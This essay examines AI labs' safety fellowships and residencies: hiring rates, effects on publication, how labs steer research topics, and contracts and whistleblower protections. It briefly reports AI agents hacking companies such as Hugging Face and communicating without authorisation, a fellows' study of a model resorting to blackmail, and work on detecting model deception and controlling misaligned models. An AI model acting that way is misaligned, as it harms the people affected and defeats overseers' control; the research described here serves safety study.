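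How much participants learn about the lab depends on the type of programme. An OpenAI resident sits among the staff for six months and can see how the company treats a safety concern that would delay a release. An Anthropic fellow in a shared workspace mostly learns what one or two mentors are like. The fellow finishes the programme knowing rather little about Anthropic as an employer, although Anthropic has learned a great deal about the fellow.

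### Why training people can be cheaper than poaching them

Fortune cited estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can push the limits of large language models. Competing for such people, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a commentary on universities' loss of AI staff.

A fellow at Anthropic costs about $125,000 in stipend and computing. If 35% of fellows join the company, it spends about $360,000 on fellowships per hire, and the other 65% still produce research. For comparison, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found from census records that the top 1% of AI scientists in American industry earned about $1.9 million a year in 2021, in 2015 dollars.

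The comparison makes the fellowship look somewhat better than it is. Most fellows aren't as good as the top 1% and may never be, and the lab must pay full salaries to those it keeps. An established researcher is useful immediately and knows how a rival lab works. The saving also disappears if another lab hires the former fellow away a year later. But the programme pays for itself if even a few trainees become excellent, and the lab can assess all of them before deciding whom to keep.

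### How many join the lab

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their conversion rates in several ways, and the differences in wording matter.

| Source and date | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 40% of the first cohort | Joined Anthropic full-time |
| Anthropic, job advertisement for the same cohorts | Over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer |
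| Anthropic, another advertisement | 25 to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts | Received an offer |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | A "really high" share of residents, but not all | Became permanent staff |
| Fortune, July 2025 | Nearly every OpenAI resident who performs well | Receives a full-time offer |
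| OpenAI, December 2025 | Some residents | May be considered for a full-time role |

Anthropic's first figure of "over 40%" probably represents only five to seven fellows, since the planned cohort was 10 to 15. One different decision would have moved the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The later figure of 35% is more reliable. If it covers most of the 200-plus people who have taken part, around 70 have joined Anthropic. The growth from a handful of hires to several dozen in under two years is therefore more interesting than the drop from 40% to 35%.

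The 35% figure counts fellows who joined Anthropic to work on AI safety, so it may also exclude a fellow from the systems performance stream who joined to make training faster. The share who joined in any role could be higher. Some fellows presumably turn down job offers, but dividing 35% by 40% doesn't give a reliable acceptance rate because the two figures cover different cohorts.

OpenAI has never published the percentage of residents it hires. Fortune's version sounds like a very high rate, but it depends on how many residents perform well. If only half did, OpenAI could make an offer to every good performer and still keep just half of the residents. In a 2025 advertisement, OpenAI expected residents to "become full time contributors" over the six months, but under the 2026 notice, even consideration for a job depends on business needs. This change could reflect a lower rate of hiring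 or just more careful legal wording.

Hehir reported that every resident who had received an offer from OpenAI by August 2024 had accepted it. That is understandable, since they had left other careers to come and OpenAI pays very well. But it also means that universities, nonprofits and governments could hire only the residents OpenAI had not made offers to, at least until some of the others left years later.

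This was less true of Anthropic if some of its fellows declined offers. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the number of offers, acceptances and departures for each cohort in one short table.

### Named careers

The people OpenAI names in its publicity all stayed at the company. Christine McLeavey, a Scholar and Fellow in 2018, was managing its Multimodal team by the time OpenAI launched the Residency. Christina Kim, a Scholar in 2021, became a software engineer on the Applied AI team. Hart Andrin, the former hedge-fund researcher, had been a research scientist on the Frontiers team for 15 months when he spoke in 2024. Hehir added that some former residents had become managers.

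Of the four people OpenAI names in its recruitment material, only Jonathan Ward, who was joining the Alignment team, was clearly going into safety research. Such a small, selected group can't show where most participants go, but it illustrates that people who join a lab often do so to build more capable models. This is unsurprising at OpenAI, whose Residency has no safety focus.

Andrin also described what he would have done otherwise. Knowing only what he knew before the Residency, he would probably have stayed in finance or gone into academic mathematics. OpenAI took him from a hedge fund rather than from an outside safety group. With what he had since learned about AI, he said, he might have worked on education, health care or policy research, including how to distribute AI safely and fairly. A lab's own programme can leave people interested in outside work that they might not have considered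 before.

Most well-known moves out of labs involve established staff. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, which now evaluates models from several labs. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, left to found the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither came to prominence through a residency. Their careers show that someone can learn the work inside a lab and then use that knowledge to check labs from outside, though learning it may take years longer than a four-month fellowship.

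### Participants who go elsewhere

Anthropic says it has supported "many more fellows" to work full-time on safety at other organisations, but doesn't say how many or name the organisations. A fellow who moved to METR, one who started a doctorate and one who joined another frontier lab could all count, though these moves would differ in how much they increase the number of independent evaluators.

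Data on independent fellowships give some idea of where participants go when no lab runs the programme. One informal analysis covered 647 current participants and alumni of nine programmes, including MATS, Pivotal and the governance fellowship GovAI. Its compiler estimated that roughly 4.5% of them, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The compiler used AI tools and made quick judgments about who counted as working in safety, so the estimate could easily be off by a few percentage points.

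This 4.5% can't be compared with Anthropic's 35% to judge how many people independent programmes send to labs, because it excludes everyone on the labs' safety teams, while the 35% counts only people in safety jobs. The nine programmes also differ a lot. Some train people for policy work or journalism, and few of their alumni would want a job training models. MATS, the closest to a lab residency, supplied 218 of the 647. Even if all 30 people in other lab jobs had come from MATS, they would be only 14% of its participants, which is some evidence that technical safety training doesn't mainly produce capabilities researchers.

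About 11% of the 647 fellows in the same data did a second fellowship afterwards. The share ranged from none at the two smallest programmes, through 7% at MATS, to 20% at ERA, a programme based in Cambridge. Some people need six months of training instead of three, so a second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure. But someone living from one stipend to the next will find a permanent offer from a lab hard to refuse.

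The new MATS Residency, which is not run by a lab, offers experienced safety researchers an alternative. It gives them 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious research agenda, followed by four to eight weeks of help finding what to do next. Two years is long enough to attempt a project that might fail. But the post is temporary and requires experience that most people finishing a four-month fellowship won't have.

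### What a move into industry does to public research

Researchers who join a company may publish fewer papers than they otherwise would have. Economists have measured this effect for AI researchers in general, but not for residents or safety researchers.

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US census data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who moved from a university into industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. People who change jobs may be more ambitious or more unhappy than those who stay, so comparing two groups of movers is better than comparing movers with people who stayed.

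The two groups had been on similar paths before the move. Three years afterwards, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the university group's path. The model estimates effects in logarithms, and its estimate for papers was −1.04. Since e^−1.04 is 0.35, output fell to about 35% of the expected level. The effect on patents was +1.84, and e^1.84 is 6.3, an increase of 530%. That percentage is large because few of these researchers had patented anything before. Their chance of receiving a patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Their pay rose by 63% relative to that of researchers who stayed in universities.

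Akcigit and colleagues count every job outside universities and colleges as "industry", so an AI researcher who left Stanford for a nonprofit evaluator would be grouped with one who left for Google. Their result therefore describes leaving academia, which isn't quite the same as joining a lab. The moves they studied also predate Anthropic's founding in 2021.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, looked more narrowly at six large companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They compared computer scientists who joined one of them with those who took tenure-track jobs, university posts that can become permanent. Five years after the move, the company group was publishing 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The gap was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

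The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but both compare industry researchers with people whose careers depend on publishing. A tenure-track academic who stops writing papers may lose their job. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that future company staff published much more just before they moved, perhaps because they were trying to get hired, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. They estimate that moves to the six companies result in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year, but warn that the rise before the move means the true number could be higher or lower.

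The evidence conflicts on whether fewer papers means less useful research. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and others, used the publication database OpenAlex and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became less likely to write anything that others cited, but more likely to write a paper in the most cited tenth of AI papers. Both could be true if companies publish little and select it carefully. In that case, an unusual idea with no obvious use might never be published.

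Selection makes it hard to tell how moving to industry affects researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers with more influential work, and those in deep learning, were more likely to leave for industry. People at the peak of their influence often become less influential afterwards wherever they work, so a decline after the move may not be caused by it.

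The 65% figure is probably too pessimistic for safety fellows. Many were engineers or physicists who had never published on AI, so joining a lab did not stop them from writing public safety papers. Andrin, for example, would not have written any at his hedge fund. Anthropic's safety team also publishes a good deal, including work by former fellows. The loss is more plausible for a doctoral student in machine learning who would otherwise have become a professor, writing papers and training students.

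### How a paper changes a participant's prospects

A residency can push people towards industry even if the host lab never offers them a job, because they often leave with a publication. Miserocchi and colleagues tested how much one paper matters, using about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so researchers can find rejected authors whose work was about as good as that of accepted authors.

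Reviewers score each paper out of 10, and a 6 means it is just good enough to accept. Luck plays a large part in decisions near that score. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. But ICLR has no sharp score cut-off, so they couldn't simply compare authors on either side of one.

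Instead, they estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the reviewers' scores and the author's age, education and career so far. They gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p), so a rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance has a weight of 4, and one with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.25. With these weights, the rejected group resembles the accepted group on average, and any later difference in their careers should come mainly from acceptance.

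An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Without the weights, the increase was about 2 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate), reaching 9.4 points by the third year. Among early-career researchers, a paper led to more jobs at the big companies for men and more tenure-track posts for women.

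These figures depend on the weights capturing everything important. An editor and, later, an employer may both have noticed a brilliant idea in a paper with middling scores. The six companies include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The papers also date from before ChatGPT, when a publication may have been worth more or less to an employer than it is now.

Still, the result is relevant to a programme in which at least 65% of participants publish. Large technology companies look for evidence such as a first paper at a major conference, and they pay far more than a nonprofit can. If even 5% of fellows went to such a company because of a paper, outside safety groups would lose a modest number of people in addition to those who join the lab itself. A blog post or workshop paper would presumably have a smaller effect.

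### Who loses when a lab hires

Some people in effective altruism complain that AI safety training has become a recruitment scheme for Anthropic. They worry that ambitious young people learn to see a lab job as the natural reward and then become reluctant to support anything the labs oppose. Others answer that effective altruists do a disproportionate share of the unglamorous safety work outside the labs. Both can be true, because the movement can supply most of the staff of small nonprofits while its most sought-after members go to a lab.

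Labs need safety researchers, if only to test models before release. A safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI can change the training of a system that many millions of people will use. If these companies couldn't recruit people who worry about catastrophic risks, they would probably hire people who worry less and keep building models at the same speed.

Outside organisations need former participants because an evaluator can tell the public that a lab's safety claims are wrong, which the lab's own staff may be unable to do. Safety staff inside a company can also be overruled, or moved to other work when a product is late. Losing one good researcher may force an outside group of 20 to abandon a project, whereas a lab with hundreds can absorb the loss.

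Conversion rates alone can't show whether a fellowship leaves outside safety groups better or worse off. As an invented example, suppose that 15 of every 100 fellows would have worked for outside groups without the programme, and that 35 join the lab with it. If 25 of the others go to outside groups, those groups gain ten people compared with having no programme. If only ten do, they lose five. The conversion rate is 35% in both cases, so the important number is how many of the others go to outside groups, which Anthropic describes as "many more".

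Because the lab chooses first, outside groups might gain ten people and still lose the two or three they most needed. This concern is weakest for people like Andrin, who had no plans to work on AI, and strongest for those already committed to safety, such as a MATS alumnus who does an Anthropic fellowship next. Anthropic's fellowship attracts both. It probably adds to the total number of safety researchers, since it takes many people from other fields, but it would do more for independent oversight if it recruited fewer people who were already on their way there.

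## How lab priorities can shape later research

Participants who never join a lab may still spend years on questions that a lab chose, even without pressure to do so. A newcomer works on a topic that a mentor proposed, publishes on it, and then finds it easier to continue than to switch to another. If many people do this, researchers outside the labs will study much the same problems as researchers inside them, and few people will work on problems that don't interest any lab.

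Nina Panickssery's career, as MATS describes it, is an example of how lab priorities can shape later research. She joined MATS in summer 2023 and worked under Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Her project became a paper on steering Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, by adding a calculated direction to its internal activity while it generates text. The paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Panickssery then joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and has since mentored several groups of new researchers on alignment projects at MATS and at SPAR, a part-time research programme. MATS picked her story because it went well, and she might have chosen the same subject without the fellowship.

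### From a first project to a research agenda

A first paper gives its author a specialism. Someone who has published only on jailbreaks looks like a jailbreak researcher to employers and funders. That person also knows the literature, so a second paper on jailbreaks takes much less time than a first paper on anything else. If this effect is strong, former residents' later papers should stay close to the topic of their residency even after they stop working with their mentors. The effect should be strongest for people who arrived with no publications and weak for established researchers who had already published many papers.

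A residency may influence a researcher's methods for longer than it influences their choice of topic. An Anthropic fellow who spends four months running automated conversations with public models gets good at that method, and may later pass over questions that require mathematical proofs or interviews with users. If so, former participants who change topic should still use the lab's methods more than other researchers on the new topic do. The difference may be small for tools like Petri, which Anthropic released to everyone. AI research agents could shrink it further by writing the code for unfamiliar methods, which would make switching easier.

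After the placement ends, mentors still write references, co-author papers and sometimes review work in the same small field, so former fellows have a reason to keep working on topics their mentors value. If they act on it, they will keep publishing with lab staff and change topics when their mentors do. When a mentor changes employers, researchers can better separate the mentor's influence from the company's. If a mentor leaves Anthropic to work on something different and former fellows take up the new topic, they are probably responding to the mentor. If they stay with Anthropic's priorities, the company may have influenced them more, or they may simply like the topic.

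Some former participants become mentors. MATS organises its streams around research agendas led by one or more mentors, so a former fellow who leads a stream largely decides what several newcomers study. A lab's topics should therefore become more common in an independent programme a year or two after the lab's former participants start mentoring there, and the change should be smaller in programmes without such mentors.

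Whether a topic spreads or dies out depends heavily on how many of the people working on it become mentors. Suppose 100 fellows work on a topic, 40 are still working on it two years later, and ten of those become mentors. If each mentor introduces two newcomers a year to the topic for five years, they bring in 100 people, as many as the original group. Five mentors would bring in only 50. A lab could therefore have a lasting effect on the field even if most of its fellows, 60 of the 100 in this example, change topic.

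Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on former residents. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which analyses data on about 600 fellows, lists several related questions for future research, including how many alumni still work on safety after one, two or three years and which fellowships lead to which labs. The available evidence is less direct, covering the topics that labs favour and the effects of industry ties on neighbouring fields.

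### Which safety problems the labs work on

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) recorded the labs' priorities just before the first safety residencies opened. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category that fit best. The last column of the table compares these categories with the topics that Anthropic and OpenAI named for their safety fellows in 2026. Anthropic's topics come from Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, and OpenAI's come from its own announcement.

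| Research area | Papers | Share | Named as a fellowship topic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including on work that people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% | Anthropic, as "scalable oversight" |
| Mechanistic interpretability, or explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% | Anthropic |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Both |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | OpenAI |
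| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Neither |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Neither |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about a system's behaviour | 2 | 3% | Neither |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% | Neither |
| Model organisms, or simple demonstrations of misbehaviour to test remedies on | 1 | 1% | Neither |
| Multi-agent safety, or risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Neither |
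| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Perhaps OpenAI, as "agentic oversight" |

The four areas with the most papers are all among the topics the labs listed for their fellowships, and most of the other areas aren't. Both labs gave examples rather than complete lists, so the match is less close than it appears. They also named topics outside these categories, such as privacy at OpenAI and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) at Anthropic.

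Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: improving its reputation, complying with regulation, and making its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so it isn't surprising that companies did so much of it. The analysis leaves out what founders and staff personally care about, which may matter a lot at a company like Anthropic.

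"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identifies three areas with few or no papers where companies' incentives are expected to remain weak: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. According to the review, progress in these areas might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities fund it. If residencies mostly pass on the labs' existing interests, they will train few people to work in these areas.

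The forecast already looks too pessimistic about model organisms. Anthropic's fellows have since produced the blackmail and owl experiments, which both show worrying behaviour in a simple setting. A fellowship can evidently broaden a lab's research as well as pass it on to new researchers.

Multi-agent safety is a more worrying case. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies and communicated with each other without authorisation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). More papers might not have prevented this, but if the field had copied the labs' published priorities of two years earlier, few people would have studied such a problem. Delaney and colleagues could count only published papers, so the labs may have known more about multi-agent safety than their count of zero suggests.

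Their review also leaves out research on what happens after a model's release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included such research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with 795 from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to sort the papers and searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find those on high-stakes uses and harms, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial applications. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with these subjects. Companies had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and left research on bias to universities.

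Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to commercial incentives, since a company that documents harm from its product may lose customers or help somebody sue it. That is plausible, but only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these subjects, and with samples this small the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. Commercial incentives can't directly explain why academics neglect the same problems. Access to data probably explains more of the gap, as Strauss and colleagues also argue, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. Even with the training from a residency, a former fellow who wanted to study how chatbots affect teenagers would struggle to get the data.

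### What industry ties do in neighbouring fields

If lab mentors and their former participants kept working together, they would probably cite each other often. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern among industry-funded papers in general. They used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no stated funding.

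Industry-funded papers had also become more likely to cite each other, but the preference was only about 2%. Some of it may reflect subject matter, since a paper about very large models has to cite others on the subject, and companies paid for many of those. The data also end before Anthropic or OpenAI had opened a safety fellowship. This is therefore weak evidence that residencies create a closed circle of researchers.

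Research on social media gives stronger evidence about the topics researchers choose. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted a paper as tied to industry if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, at least one author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff, or worked for them. By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties, though only 20% disclosed any in the text.

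They then grouped the papers into five topics based on shared citations to earlier work. If industry ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the papers in each group should have had them. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common than expected in papers on how people share misinformation, but few papers on platform dynamics had them. Research on platform dynamics is the most likely to find that a company's own product causes harm. Research on misinformation sharing often tests how individual users respond to false headlines, which directs attention to the users.

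There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation as on platform dynamics, but they received half as many citations each, so the two topics received similar numbers of academic citations in total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that industry money may have increased the amount of research on a subject that other scientists found less interesting.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' figures on individual researchers are relevant to what happens when mentors become referees. Only 21% of authors had company ties, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. About a third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals published. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11% were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The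 study found no such papers among those handled by editors without ties.

A company can therefore affect a field by working with a few people who publish a lot and judge other people's work. The few residents who become well-known mentors and reviewers may likewise matter more than the average participant. The true rate of industry ties is probably higher than 49%, since public records revealed only 14% of the years in which editors had received company funding.

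Unlike a social media company, an AI lab that wants customers and governments to take AI risk seriously has some incentive to support research that shows its own model behaving badly. Anthropic, for example, paid for the blackmail experiment and publicises it. The incentive may not extend to a finding that reflects badly on the lab alone, such as a model's harmful effect on its users.

### The same topics outside the labs

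If lab residencies steer people towards certain topics, independent fellowships should offer a different mix. Garg's survey, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), provides a way to check. It takes the projects and mentors that four independent programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) list publicly and labels each by theme, treating every project as a judgement about what newcomers should learn.

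The independent programmes cover a wider range of subjects than the labs' safety topics do. MATS has tracks in theory, policy and governance, and biosecurity as well as experimental research. Pivotal covers governance and risks that involve both AI and biology. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic's economics and policy track narrows the difference somewhat, since its fellows may study AI governance and labour markets.

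In technical research there is clear overlap. One of the SPAR projects, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and stop the model before it acts. The project takes its examples of such behaviour from the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows. A good paper can spread a lab's interests much faster than former participants can. Because the fellows published their results, nobody in Berkeley had to do a residency to take up their question.

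The independent programmes aren't a clean comparison group, because labs supply some of their mentors. Pivotal's advertisement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, lists Google DeepMind first among the organisations its mentors come from, and MATS has mentors from Anthropic. If projects at these programmes resemble the labs' own, lab staff may have proposed them. Comparing lab mentors' projects with other mentors' projects at the same programme would avoid this. Even then, the project lists record what mentors offer, which may differ from what newcomers study afterwards.

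### Influence or selection

None of this isolates the effect of a residency, because fellows are likely to share the lab's research interests before they arrive. People apply to work with mentors whose research they like, and mentors prefer applicants who know something about the subject. Suppose 60% of a lab's former fellows worked on interpretability, compared with 30% of other safety researchers. If 55% of the fellows had already wanted to work on interpretability when they applied, the residency could have raised the share by only five percentage points, even though the gap between the two groups is 30 points.

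Outside funders could produce the same pattern, since a former fellow who stays in interpretability may be following grants that would exist without the lab. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives across AI safety discourage ambitious research. If Braun is right, a cautious choice of topic after a residency may have little to do with the lab. In a reply, the user Buck argues that interpretability was probably bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful, and that its air of ambition made the research worse. Because safety researchers disagree about which topics get too much attention, even proof that residencies shift research towards the labs' topics wouldn't show that the shift is harmful.

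The studies of industry funding have the same weakness. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that they can't tell whether ties to companies change researchers' priorities or whether companies support researchers who already share theirs.

Whether a lab changes residents' interests or selects people who already share its own matters less for the field than for the individual. In a hypothetical example, 50 newcomers want to study interpretability and 50 want to study multi-agent safety. A lab gives places to 30 people from the interpretability group. Three years later, 80% of those 30 and 40% of everyone else are still in the field. That leaves 32 interpretability researchers (24 former residents and eight others) and 20 in multi-agent safety. Interpretability's share has risen from 50% to 62% without anyone changing their research interests.

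If labs select participants who already share their priorities, that is a good reason to doubt that the labs change what participants think. But labs may still tilt the field towards their own interests through whom they select. Funders worried about this can pay for work on neglected topics without first establishing whether selection or influence caused the tilt.

Labs could fairly easily measure how their priorities influence individual researchers. When two fellows want the same project and it has room for only one, the lab could draw lots and check what each is studying three years later. Since both wanted the project, a consistent difference across many pairs would show how much a first project shapes later work. Comparing residents with applicants on the waiting list could show the effect of the residency as a whole, if the lab asked applicants about their preferred topics before they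 saw any pitches.

### What a stay in a lab can teach a critic

Learning a lab's priorities is arguably useful, even for people who later criticise the lab. Labs see their models' failures first, so their researchers may know which problems are real and which only sound alarming. An outsider can easily spend a year defending against an attack that no longer works. If labs know better which problems are urgent, a residency is worthwhile partly because it steers newcomers towards those problems.

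Outside assessors want this sort of knowledge too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that a lab's employees "help you find your blind spots", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She was criticising the limits that OpenAI had placed on its new embedded assessors, none of whom can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, though they can ask for people to be added. A former resident who joins such an organisation already has some idea of what to ask, even if confidentiality prevents them from repeating what they know.

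Some of the most specific criticism of OpenAI has come from people who worked there. Jan Leike co-led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that when Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". Outsiders couldn't easily find out whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

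Leike was a senior employee, however, and short-term participants learn much less, so the argument works better for embedded residents than for external fellows.

A residency may also teach people to take seriously the problems that the lab takes seriously. Someone who has spent one testing models before release may become much better at spotting a flawed safety test, yet still give little thought to how the model affects users after release. An outside evaluator would probably do best to employ both people who know how labs work and people who have never learned to see the problems as labs do.

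### Whether outside fellows can replace a safety team

Another objection is that a lab could use outside fellows as a cheap substitute for its own safety staff. This objection arose when OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026. A few hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reporting that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes this timing and asks whether an external fellowship can replace research inside the company. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. It disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months.

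OpenAI said the fellowship's purpose was to "support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent". Its announcement does not present fellows as replacements for staff.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence of why the fellowship exists, though it may reflect how the company handles publicity. The reporters had asked to interview its researchers on existential safety, so OpenAI knew an article was coming and could have chosen the day with that in mind. But the fellowship had fixed dates, a host organisation and an application form, which presumably took weeks to arrange.

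The team closures are better evidence, though also open to dispute. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was moving superalignment's work into its other research teams. Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, and all three companies argued that safety work is better done throughout a company than in one isolated group, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics replied that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. A similar dispute followed in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders reported to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

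Whatever OpenAI intended, its fellows can't do much of what an internal team does. Without internal access, they can't delay a training run or examine an unreleased model. They also couldn't have investigated the most serious of the 2026 hacks, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. That investigation required internal records, which OpenAI's staff had. The company also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine them.

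Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on that investigation. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Either way, OpenAI lost two people with direct knowledge of the incident, which new fellows with API credits can't replace.

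Fellows can add to an existing safety team. Anthropic's seem to do this, since more than a third have joined the company to work on safety, where they can act on their findings. OpenAI announced no such route for its safety fellows, so their findings will affect its models only if someone on staff has the time and authority to use them. OpenAI could largely answer the critics' objection by publishing each year how many people it employs full-time on safety and how much computing power they get. If those numbers fell while the fellowship grew, the critics would have a strong case even if the fellows' papers were good.

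## Contracts, money and future access after leaving a lab

Once a placement ends, the lab no longer decides what a former participant works on, but it may still affect what they are willing to say, because of a contract they signed, money they hold or hope for, or model access and jobs they will need later. These ties are much stronger for some participants than for others.

| Tie | External participants | Embedded participants | Participants who later joined the staff |
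|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Probably, but terms unpublished | Almost certainly | Yes, with more secrets to keep |
| Ban on criticising the lab | No known case | No known case | OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024 |
| Shares in the lab | Unlikely | Unclear | Often a large part of their pay |
| Donors with lab wealth | If they join a nonprofit | If they join a nonprofit | If they leave for a nonprofit |
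| Need for access, references and jobs | Yes | Yes | Mainly if they leave to assess labs |

### Secrecy, criticism and working for a rival

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and based on public facts. A former resident who writes that a lab's published safety test was badly designed could break this clause without revealing any secrets. A non-compete clause keeps someone from working for a rival for a set time.

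Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

When OpenAI's exit terms became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of the former employees who had signed it. That August, Altman repeated that OpenAI had removed its power to cancel equity and the duty to stay silent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI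 partners with AI Safety Institute* quotes him as wanting current and former employees to "be able to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it still mattered, because while the agreements were secret, nobody outside could tell whether a quiet former employee was content or afraid of losing a lot of money. Residents were probably the least affected, since someone who leaves after six months has little or no equity to lose by refusing to sign. The agreements were mainly a risk for participants who had converted to permanent jobs and stayed for years.

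Non-competes are a smaller problem for most participants, because California law voids nearly all of them. A resident in San Francisco can join a rival lab or an evaluator immediately after finishing. British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, so participants in London should check their contracts for one.

Whistleblower law helps employees more than fellows. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of large AI developers who work on serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for warning the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to prevent such warnings. But the law defines a catastrophe as something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and external fellows aren't the lab's employees. An older state law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government,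 though a lab can do sloppy safety testing without breaking any law.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may have widened the protection a little. Under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company can't retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on its shareholders, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this can also cover employees of the company's contractors. A fellow formally employed by a third party might therefore be protected if they report that Anthropic misled investors about safety. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

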